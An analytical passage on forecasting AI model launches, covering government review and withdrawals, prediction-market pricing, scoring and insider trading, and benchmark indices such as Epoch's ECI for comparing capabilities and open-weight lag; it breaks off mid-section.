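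A forecasting question should name a country because a government can restrict a model in some places and not others. OpenAI began expanding the preview internationally before the general release, so "available worldwide" could have described a model that most people still couldn't use. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed available to American citizens and become unavailable to everyone else. A question about withdrawal should state whether a partial restriction counts and how long a restriction has to last.

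Withdrawal means something different for an open-weight model because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the developer no longer controls the published weights. An order could still close the developer's service or stop hosting companies from offering the model. The question should therefore name the service or download page that has to go offline.

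### Adding government action to the forecast

Anthropic and OpenAI launched 13 models or groups of models between the signing of the order and 17 November, including Sonnet 5.5. As far as outsiders know, the government delayed one of them, GPT-5.6. The rule of succession used for company delays puts the chance of a government delay at the next launch at (1 + 1)/(13 + 2), or 13%. Counting only the ten launches after GPT-5.6, none of which had a known government delay, gives 1/12, or 8%. A reasonable estimate is about 10%, and it should be higher for a new top model than for a cheaper one. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't count as a government delay because CBS News reported that OpenAI itself chose not to release it.

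The formula for company delays also works for government ones. With Anthropic's average interval of 29 days, the chance of a release within 30 days is 64%. A 10% chance of a 13-day hold lowers it to 62%, and a 10% chance of a 30-day hold lowers it to 58%. The effect is larger when a company plans to launch just before the deadline. If a forecaster is 90% sure that the company will be ready on time, a 10% chance of a hold past the deadline lowers the forecast to 81%.

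A review that applies equally to every model has almost no effect on release intervals. If each Claude model spends 30 days in government review while the company prepares the next one, launches can still come 29 days apart. As with company delays, a forecast based on intervals since August should therefore add time only for unusual holds and changes in the rules.

Only questions about whether a model will be available on a certain day need a separate estimate for withdrawals. One of the 13 launches ended in a withdrawal, so the rule of succession again gives 13%. Suppose this is the chance of an order in the first 30 days after launch, that the order is equally likely on any of those days, and that access takes 19 days to return. The model would then be offline on day 30 in 19/30 of the cases with an order, so the overall chance that it is offline that day is 13% × 19/30, or about 8%. This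 estimate is rough because it is based on only one withdrawal.

### A known clock or official discretion

Government review could in principle make release dates easier to predict. If every review took exactly 30 days and officials published its starting date, a forecaster could add 30 days to find the earliest launch date. If a review were equally likely to end on any day from the first to the thirtieth, the average delay would fall to about 15 days, but the standard deviation would rise from zero to 30/√12, or almost nine days. Companies would probably prefer the shorter average delay, but the fixed period would make launch dates easier to forecast.

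In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but distinguishes a process with published thresholds and limited timelines from one that depends on relationships and politics. The American system is much closer to the second. Export-control rules have long stated publicly what strength of encryption they cover, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy suggests a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Forecasters could then stop allowing for a review of models below the threshold.

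Forecasters have also lost a source of information. Shortly after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Leaks have partly filled the gap. According to Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, The Information reported the restrictions on GPT-5.6 one day before the preview began. Axios reported the government's approval one day before the public launch. Such a report is strong evidence for a forecast with a deadline later that week, but it comes too late for one made a month ahead.

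## Using and scoring prediction markets on launch dates

A prediction market lets people bet on an event, and the price of the bet gives a rough probability that the event will happen. A price for a launch date can reflect the time between past releases, leaks, announced delays and government reviews, because traders can profit from information that others have overlooked. The best-known exchanges are Polymarket, which runs on a public blockchain, and Kalshi, which is regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A third site, Manifold, uses play money.

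### How a contract works

A contract on a launch date pays $1 if the developer releases the model by the deadline, and nothing otherwise. If it costs 60 cents, someone who thinks the chance of a launch is 75% will want to buy it, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can buy the opposite contract, "No", for about 40 cents, which pushes the price of the first contract down. If the price settles at 60 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 60%.

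At any moment there is a highest price that a buyer offers (the bid) and a lowest price that a seller accepts (the ask). The usual estimate is the midpoint between them. Fees add to the cost of trading. Hari (2026), in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, gives Kalshi's formula, in which P is the price in dollars:

Fee = 0.07 × number of contracts × P × (1 − P)

The fee on 100 contracts is $1.74 at 46 cents and $0.74 at 88 cents, so a buyer at 88 cents needs an almost 89% chance of winning to break even. Prices close to 100% are harder to interpret. PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that pushing a price from 97% to 99.9% means risking $99.90 to win ten cents, so few traders bother, even if they are certain of the outcome.

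### The wording of one market

In December 2025 traders could bet on the day OpenAI would next release a frontier model. The market had 24 contracts, one for each day from 8 to 30 December and one for any later date. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so that day's contract paid out. Accrue's *What day will OpenAI next release a new frontier model?* reproduces the rules.

A model counted only once the general public could access it, and "a closed beta or any form of private access" did not qualify. Without that rule the date would be hard to establish, because a developer can add private testers over several weeks and forbid them to talk about it. The rule would have excluded the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. But an open waiting list did count, so the contract could have paid out while most people on the list were still waiting.

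OpenAI's own descriptions largely determined which models counted as "frontier". The rules required a general-purpose model that the company described as one of its most capable or as a next-generation flagship, with no minimum benchmark score. This avoided arguments about which test to use, but it made the answer depend on marketing. The rules excluded single-task models and cheaper versions such as GPT-5 mini. GPT-6.1 Sol would have been a difficult case because it had a higher version number than GPT-6 Astra but was a cheaper model. The exchange would have had to look at how OpenAI described it, and then at news reports.

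A one-day delay in public access can change how a launch-date contract resolves. On 2 September 2026, Polymarket traders gave Astra an 85.5% chance of release by the following day. OpenAI announced the model on 3 September, but subscribers had to wait until at least the next day to use it. Schoon (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*, described it in the headline as one "that you can't use just yet". If the contract excluded private access, it should have resolved to no, even though its buyers had correctly predicted the day of the announcement.

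### Turning deadlines into a range of dates

Exchanges often offer the same question with several deadlines. Subtracting each price from the next gives the chance of a launch between the two dates. On 24 March 2026, PredictMarketCap listed the launch of GPT-5.5 at 58% by 30 April and 89% by 30 June. Traders therefore saw a 31% chance of a launch in May or June and an 11% chance of a later one or none.

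A forecaster can also estimate the median date by assuming that the 58% is spread evenly over the 37 days to 30 April. The cumulative probability then reaches 50% after 37 × 50/58, or about 32 days, which is 25 April. GPT-5.5 came out two days earlier, on 23 April. The estimate was this close partly by luck, because traders had not said how the 58% was spread across those days.

Kalshi's prices for GPT-6 on the afternoon of 2 September, which Hari recorded, show what can go wrong:

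| GPT-6 released before | Bid and ask | Midpoint | Chance added since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2026 | 84–89 cents | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| 1 October 2026 | 87–89 cents | 88% | 1.5% |
| 1 November 2026 | 92–94 cents | 93% | 5% |
| 1 January 2027 | 92–93 cents | 92.5% | −0.5% |

A launch in November or December can't have a negative probability, so a forecaster should treat the −0.5% as zero and ignore differences of a cent or two between deadlines. If the error were large, a trader could make a certain profit by buying Yes for the later deadline and No for the earlier one, since at least one of them must pay $1. Here Yes for January cost 93 cents and No for November cost 8 cents, which is more than $1 in total even before fees, so nobody had a reason to correct the prices.

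Kalshi also had a contract on Astra that would pay out whatever OpenAI named the model, while the GPT-6 contract required "a model called GPT-6 or greater". For release before 1 October, the Astra contract stood at 98.5% and the GPT-6 contract at 88%. Dividing 88 by 98.5 gives 89%, which was the traders' estimate that Astra would be called GPT-6 if it came out in time. The Astra contract was the better guide to the release date because it didn't depend on the name, and it showed that traders had almost no doubt about the date.

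### GPT-6 from early prices to launch

In March, Polymarket traders gave GPT-6 a 21% chance of release by 30 June, and the contract resolved to no. By July, the chance of release by 30 September had reached about 78%, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. OpenAI then slowed its work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. On 19 August, the same outlet reported prices of 59% for a release of Astra by 15 September and 72% by the end of September.

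Kalshi's GPT-6 contract for the same deadline stood at about 46% on 30 August. Most of the difference probably came from uncertainty about the model's name rather than growing doubts about the date. According to the only reporting on the name, from July, OpenAI had not decided whether to call the model GPT-6 or release it as another GPT-5 model, such as GPT-5.7. The Taiwanese report treated Astra and GPT-6 as one product, so a reader could easily have mistaken the difference between the two contracts' prices for a 26-point fall.

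On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release and that the model would be available "soon". The contract on Astra's release before 18 September rose from 73% the previous night to 93% by the morning of 2 September. The GPT-6 contract for 1 October climbed to 61% by 4 a.m., fell as low as 17% by 11 a.m. and was back at 83% to 85% soon after noon. OpenAI published nothing that day, and Hari found no other news that explained the reversal. The next day the company announced the model as GPT-6 Astra.

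Hari had also asked six AI models for probabilities, giving them the public record and the contract rules but not the prices. Their median probability that GPT-6 would launch before October was 32%. They expected Astra to launch in time but doubted it would be called GPT-6, because OpenAI had used only "Astra" in five official statements. That was a reasonable reading of the public evidence, but the traders who bought at lunchtime did better.

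### Scoring prices against a base rate

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

For comparison, the main GPT numbers from GPT-2 to GPT-5 arrived 16, 33 and 29 months apart, an average of 26 months. Using the constant-rate formula with that average gives these scores for GPT-6 before 1 October, which resolved to yes:

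| Date in 2026 | Kalshi price | Brier score | Base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August | 46% | 0.29 | 4.0% | 0.92 |
| 2 September, 11 a.m. | 19% | 0.66 | 3.6% | 0.93 |
| 2 September, 3 p.m. | 88% | 0.01 | 3.6% | 0.93 |

The market scored much better than the base rate on all three occasions, but the base rate was a weak benchmark because it didn't account for OpenAI's statement that a major model was about to come out. A forecaster who thought a launch was nearly certain and gave even odds that the model would be called GPT-6 would have forecast about 49% and scored 0.26. That is better than the market's score at 11 a.m. and slightly better than its score on 30 August.

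Scoring forecasts on one successful launch also favours whoever gave the highest probability, so a fairer test includes questions that resolved to no. PredictMarketCap's prices of 24 March cover five questions with clear outcomes. For GPT-5.5, the base rates below use OpenAI's average interval of 52 days in 2025. For GPT-6 they use 26 months, and for Claude 5 they use about 264 days, the average time between whole-number versions from the first Claude to Claude 4.

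| Question | Market | Base rate | Outcome | Market's Brier score | Base rate's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 by 30 April | 58% | 51% | Yes | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 by 30 June | 89% | 85% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 by 30 June | 21% | 12% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Claude 5 by 31 March | 4% | 3% | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 5 by 30 April | 22% | 13% | No | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Both methods average 0.06. Five questions about three models are too few to show which is better, but they suggest that a market has little advantage over simple arithmetic a month or more ahead, when there is not much news to trade on.

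The choice of questions makes both methods look more accurate than they are. The same list gave Gemini 3.5 a 26% chance of release by the end of May and 39.5% by the end of June, and Google announced it before June. If both contracts resolved to yes, the market's average score over seven questions rises to 0.17. DeepSeek V4 is excluded because PredictMarketCap listed its price as 4.9% but also reported a one-day rise of 36 points, and a price can't rise by more than the level it reaches.

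Published summaries can also be out of date. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) gave Claude 5 a 36% chance of release by 30 April. Its list still treated GPT-5.3 as unreleased even though April was more than half over, so the price may have been weeks old. Anyone scoring a market should use timestamped prices, preferably from the exchange.

### Ambiguous names and disputed dates

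Manifold's *June 2026 AI model releases* (2026) was a market on which models would come out that month. The answer "Kimi K3 (or any Kimi model)" resolved to yes. Kimi K3 did not launch until 16 July, so a different Kimi model must have triggered the resolution. A forecaster who read only "Kimi K3" would have wrongly recorded a June launch for K3.

The question's creator also ruled that Claude Fable 5 counted as "Claude Mythos (or any variant)" because it appeared to be in the same class. Alibaba's blog dated Qwen3.7-Plus to 31 May, but a trader argued that the date was an effect of time zones and that the model had come out 16 hours after MiniMax M3, which the creator had already counted as a June release. The trader also complained that the creator was betting on the question. Qwen eventually resolved to yes as well. Real-money exchanges write stricter rules, but they too have to interpret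 a company's announcement when the rules don't cover a case.

### Thin trading

Traders spent $10.1 million on the December 2025 question, $9.2 million of it on the contract for 11 December, the correct day. Few people traded most of the other contracts. Struct, a site that displays trading records, shows 101 traders and about $30,000 for one of them. Value the Markets' *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* reports that on the day GPT-5.5 came out, $930 was enough to move that day's contract by five points. A five-point move in a market that small may reflect one trader's opinion.

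An analysis in Asterisk (2026) covered 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on subjects that could inform a decision, of which 5,703 had resolved. Among contracts lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but there was no significant relationship for shorter contracts. Many launch-date contracts last less than 90 days, so high volume is a weak reason to trust their prices. According to the analysis, the AI questions on both exchanges were also too poor to guide real decisions, but its main example was weekly contracts on which model is best, not contracts on launch dates.

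### People who already know the date

A few hundred employees may know a launch date that everyone else is trying to guess. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts that, in the week before GPT-5.2 came out, bet that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December. Four of them made more than $13,000 in total. Their success doesn't prove they had inside information, since news of OpenAI's urgent push to respond to Google was already public.

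OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets but did not identify the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting a Wired report, says that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

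In the largest known case, American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that the engineer used confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* reports that the account used for those trades had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Gemini 3.0 would launch. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention that bet. The CFTC brought a separate civil case, and Google put the engineer on leave (OPB, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026).

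Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Kalshi and Polymarket had both courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets provide a useful signal. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), Kalshi has since suspended and fined at least one such trader, an employee of the YouTube creator MrBeast, and reported suspicious trading to the CFTC.

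Insider trading can make a market's forecast more accurate. Suppose a Yes contract costs 60 cents and an employee knows that the launch is tomorrow. The employee keeps buying until the price reaches 95 cents, which gives everyone who looks at the market a better forecast. But whoever took the other side at 60 cents paid 40 cents for a No contract that could not win. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes insider trading as bad for traders but good for people seeking information.

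That loss can eventually make prices worse too. People who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading or demand a better price, leaving fewer people to correct ordinary mistakes. The suspicious OpenAI trades also came in the last hours or days before a launch, so they would have done little to improve a forecast made a month ahead. Others may also copy such trades. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* describes research on military bets suggesting that bots and other traders can follow suspected insiders through Polymarket's public records. A copied trade moves the price again without adding information.

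Inside knowledge could explain why the odds of the name GPT-6 jumped to 84% a day before OpenAI revealed it. But the fall to 17% that morning was just as sudden and was wrong. The number of open October contracts also dropped during the rise, from about 86,000 to 80,000, which suggests that some buyers were closing earlier bets against the name. A forecaster who sees such a jump should check whether a related contract has also moved before raising the estimate somewhat.

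### Errors about capability and errors about dates

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI models would be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

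In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd's error came partly from assuming that progress might slow from its faster 2024 pace to the older trend.

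These errors are about how good models would be by a certain date, and a company can release a much better model than expected on the expected day. Launch forecasts show no such consistent bias. In June 2026, after Fable 5 had come out, Manifold's traders gave a new GPT-5 model a 93% chance of release that month, but GPT-5.6 didn't reach the public until 9 July. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 only a 20% chance of release in June, and it came out on 30 June.

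Todd's findings are a good reason to expect the next model to be more capable than most people predict, but not to expect it earlier. Adding ten percentage points to every launch forecast would have worsened the market's average Brier score on the five March questions from 0.056 to 0.063, because the gains on GPT-5.5 were smaller than the losses on GPT-6 and Claude 5.

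## Comparing the capabilities of different releases

A launch-date market pays out when a model is released, regardless of its quality. To judge its quality, a forecaster has to compare it with models released months earlier, which were often tested on different benchmarks. Once most new models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, testers move to a harder one and seldom run it on old models. A score of 70% on this year's benchmark can therefore require more ability than 90% on last year's.

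### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, measured on the same scale, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

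Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. More capable models score higher and less capable ones lower. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
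|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep slope separates models well, but only over a narrow range. Under the formula, a model with an ECI of 160 would get about 96% on ARC-AGI and one with 165 about 98%, so their scores would barely differ. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive to small differences near that level, while a test with questions ranging from easy to hard covers more models but measures each one less precisely.

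Rearranging the formula turns a score, p, into an estimate of capability:

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α

A score of 60% on WeirdML implies an ECI of 150.5, while the same score on ARC-AGI implies 147.3. Scoring 55% instead, perhaps through bad luck, would lower the WeirdML estimate by 2.6 points and the ARC-AGI estimate by only 1.0.

Software estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope together with the models' capabilities, by finding the values that best fit all the scores. A forecaster can then compare two models that share no benchmarks, as long as other models have scores on some of the same benchmarks as each of them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes give little information about its capability.

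The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, ten points in theory represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. This follows from the formula and has not been measured. Similarly, the gap between IQs of 100 and 115 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that capability had risen in a roughly straight line over time. This trend was not built into the method, because the calculation does not use release dates or computing power.

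A specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore recalculates models' scores from software or mathematics benchmarks alone, keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index. For a company choosing a model to write code, the software score is a better starting point than the general ECI.

### Why the same model's score can change

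Because the software fits everything together, new results for one model can move the scores of others. These are the scores of five models in Epoch AI's table from May 2026 and in Epoch AI's table from August:

| Model | May 2026 | August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 149.94 | 150.85 | +0.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.60 | 151.00 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 153.06 | −0.39 |
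| Muse Spark | 155.11 | 152.56 | −2.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 | 158.55 | +0.82 |

The gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro grew from 6.1 to 7.6 points, although neither model had changed. Muse Spark trailed the standard GPT-5.4 by one point in May and almost four in August. A forecaster should take every score in a comparison from the same table and save a copy of it, because a question that refers to "the ECI score" could resolve differently a few months later.

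Scores also depend on how long a model reasons before it answers. Epoch AI's table from October 2025 scored each reasoning setting separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 137.97 without extended reasoning and 142.39 with up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of it. If the frontier advances by 15 points a year, that difference equals about three and a half months of progress. The gains shrink as the reasoning gets longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 2.8 points from its first 32,000 tokens and only 0.1 from the next 32,000. GPT-5 scored 1.5 points lower on its high setting than on medium, probably because of noise.

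Epoch AI's capability index now gives each model one score, based on its best result across settings, according to AIGazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. This makes the table simpler, but the score describes what a model can do at its most expensive setting, so a company that can only afford the low setting will get less capability than the score suggests.

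A model's score also depends on the software used to test it. Testers connect the model to a program, often called a harness or scaffold, that gives it tools, runs its code and decides how many attempts it gets. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, the American government's testing unit, CAISI, measured GPT-5.5 at 79%, while the test's own organisers measured it at 85%. Testers also often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose setup mistakes can lower the models' scores. A fair comparison requires using the same harness for both models and testing the open-weight one on more than one host.

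Each score is an estimate, even when models are tested with an identical set-up. In August, Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1, with an interval of 158.7 to 164.4. Fable 5 was probably better, but the 1.4-point difference is too small to settle the ranking. Intervals can shrink as more results come in. The interval for Kimi K2.6 narrowed from almost 11 points in May to about three in August, though a change in the statistical method may account for some of that.

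### The Artificial Analysis index and time horizons

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages a model's scores on a set of current tests. It is easier to understand than the ECI, but the tests change when Artificial Analysis publishes a new version. A model that scores 90%, 80% and 70% on three tests averages 80%. If a new version replaces the first test with a harder one on which the model scores 30%, its average falls to 60%. A forecaster can therefore compare two scores only if they come from the same version. For example, Fable 5's score of 60 on version 4.1 in June 2026 cannot be compared with Fable 5.2's score of 368 in December, which is on a different Artificial Analysis scale.

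Artificial Analysis can apply a new version to old models, but the resulting rankings can be less reliable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a chart that uses version 4.1 for every model, notes that models from 2023 score so low on today's hard tests that their order is partly random. The chart omits Solar Mini, a small model, because it scored above stronger models of its time. The ECI handles old models better because it also includes the easier benchmarks that once separated them.

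METR's time horizon measures capability by how long tasks take people, rather than on an abstract scale. A model with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours. The unit is easy to picture, but it applies only to the kinds of task in METR's tests, most of which involve software. Analysts usually plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is the same distance. If two models have horizons of one and two hours, and both horizons double three times, the gap grows from one hour to eight while the ratio stays the same.

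According to Epoch AI, five points on the ECI roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a model 6.1 points ahead would handle tasks about 2.3 times as long (2^(6.1/5)). This conversion may no longer hold, so forecasters who need a time horizon are better off using a measured one if it exists.

### The expected score of the next frontier model

If capability rises in a straight line, the expected score of a new record-setting model is:

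Expected score = last record + yearly rate × days since that record/365

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that frontier capabilities rose by about eight ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year since. On 9 December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a rate of 15.5, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The record-holder that day was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November with a score of 153.1 on the August 2026 scale. Extending that score at 15.5 points a year predicts 153.1 + 15.5 × 203/365, or 161.7, for a record-setting model released 203 days later, on 9 June 2026, with a range of 160.3 to 163.1. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5, within the predicted range.

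The same calculation starting from Fable 5 gives an expected record of about 170.9 on 31 December 2026 if the record rises by 15 points a year, or 169.8 to 172.6 if it rises by 13 to 18. The real range should be wider, because Fable 5's score is uncertain by about three points either way.

The estimate for the end of December also depends on whether progress has sped up since the trend was estimated. The ECI record rose at 12.6 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and at 15.0 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to Fable 5. Over six months, the difference is little more than one point, well within the error of a single score, so the ECI showed no clear acceleration up to June. But METR's November report found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. If the ECI record has also been rising twice as fast since June, at about 30 points a year,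 the expected record at the end of December is 179. Until newer scores are available, 171 is a reasonable estimate, though it is more likely to be far too low than far too high.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, used each to predict scores up to a year ahead, and repeated this as more data came in. The main test was how well each curve predicted scores six months ahead. For the ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models that don't reason before answering and another, two to three times as steep, for models that do. On WeirdML, one straight line fitted best, perhaps because that test allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check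 answers and developers can easily train models. They also share some tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress if each release counts as a separate data point. To avoid this, the study also connected successive record-holders with a line and took a value from it for each day. A forecaster who plots only launches should do the same.

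Companies may also use their own versions of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and comparing their slopes. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, so they shouldn't go into the formula above.

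The trend describes the best available model, but many new releases don't set a record. GPT-5.6 Sol, released 30 days after Fable 5, scored 161.1, below the 163.7 that the trend predicted. A product's own past gains are a better guide to the score of its next version. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, successive versions gained 5.0, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.9 points. The average is 2.9, but a forecast for one new version should allow for a gain of anywhere from one to five points.

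### Score gap and lag

The gap between open-weight and closed models can be measured in points or in time. The score gap is the difference between the best closed and best open-weight scores on a given date. The lag is how long ago a closed model reached the best open-weight model's current score.

Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60 in Epoch AI's May table. The best closed model available that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.73, a gap of 6.1 points.

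To find the lag, a forecaster looks for the first closed model that scored at least 151.60:

| Closed model that set a record | Release date | ECI in the May table | At least 151.60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | No |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 | Yes |

Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days before K2.6, was the first closed model in the table to reach K2.6's level. But two strong closed models from summer 2025, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, have no ECI score. If Deep Think would have scored above 151.60, the lag would be 262 days.

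The score gap grows only when a closed model sets a record, whereas the lag grows by one day every day between open-weight records, even if no closed developer releases anything. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, with a score of 159.35, the score gap jumped from 6.1 to 7.8 points, while the lag had only grown from 153 to 156 days.

Dividing a score gap by the yearly rate of progress gives a rough estimate of the lag. At 15 points a year, a 6.1-point gap is a lag of about 149 days, close to the measured 153. When progress speeds up, the gap in points can grow while the lag stays the same. A six-month lag equaled four points at the rate before April 2024 and equals seven or eight now.

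### The first date a closed model matched

The rule used for K2.6 is the simplest way to measure lag. It takes the time from the first date on which a closed model scored at least as high to the open-weight model's release date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this rule to the Artificial Analysis index, counting only open-weight models that beat every earlier open-weight model.

The result depends heavily on the index. Applying the same rule to the ECI scores from August gives quite different lags for two of the chart's models:

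| Open-weight model | Lag on Artificial Analysis index 4.1 | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months (matched by Claude 3 Opus) | 3.4 months (matched by o1-mini) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months (matched by GPT-5.4) | 6.9 months (matched by Gemini 3 Pro) |

Between these models, the lag shrank by two-thirds according to the first index but doubled according to the second. The ECI is probably more accurate for DeepSeek V3, because version 4.1 is unreliable for models that old. It is less clear which index is more accurate for GLM-5.2, since both rely on current tests but combine different ones.

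A tiny change in score can also change the measured lag by months. GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 and scored 149.94 in the May table, just below GPT-5's 150.00, so its lag was 243 days. With 0.07 more points it would have passed GPT-5, and the first closed model to match it would have been GPT-5 Pro, reducing the lag to 182 days. In the August table it scored 150.85, above GPT-5 Pro as well, and its lag fell to 140 days. Kimi K2.6's score fell by 0.6 points in the same update, but its lag stayed at 153 days because no closed model had scored between its old and new values.

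Closed models improve in jumps, and an open-weight model's score often falls between those of two successive closed models. One way to smooth the dates is to draw a straight line between the scores of GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. That line reaches K2.6's score of 151.60 on about 25 October 2025, which makes K2.6's lag 177 days. Reasonable choices like this one can change a lag by weeks, which matters when forecasters report lags to the day.

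### A daily comparison that allows for error

The simple rule treats scores as exact and measures the lag only on release days. Epoch AI addressed both problems in its study covering 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it identified the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far, then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. That day's lag is the time since that date, and the final figure is the average over all days.

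The study decides what counts as significantly better using a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data used. Software randomly draws a new set of benchmark scores from the original set. The new set is the same size, but some scores appear more than once and others not at all. The software then recalculates every model's ECI, and repeats the whole process many times. If an open-weight model beats a past leader in at least 5% of the repetitions, the study treats it as having plausibly caught up.

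The comparison always uses two scores from the same repetition. A set of data that happens to make a benchmark look harder can raise both models' scores. Comparing scores from different repetitions would make that shared change look like a difference between the models.

Suppose that Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in 20% of repetitions, GPT-5.2 Pro in 8% and GPT-5.3 Codex in 3% (these figures are invented). GPT-5.2 Pro would then be the latest leader that K2.6 has plausibly caught up with, even though GPT-5.2 Pro's published score is 2.6 points higher. GPT-5.2 Pro held the lead until 4 February 2026, the day before GPT-5.3 Codex came out, so the lag on K2.6's release day would be 75 days. The simple rule gives 153 days, about twice as long.

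This is why the study's average lag is four months under the 5% criterion but six months if the open-weight model's own score has to be higher than the closed model's. The 5% criterion counts uncertainty in an open-weight model's favor, so a model with few test results could appear to catch up sooner than an equally good model with many.

The stricter version can be approximated from the scores in the May table:

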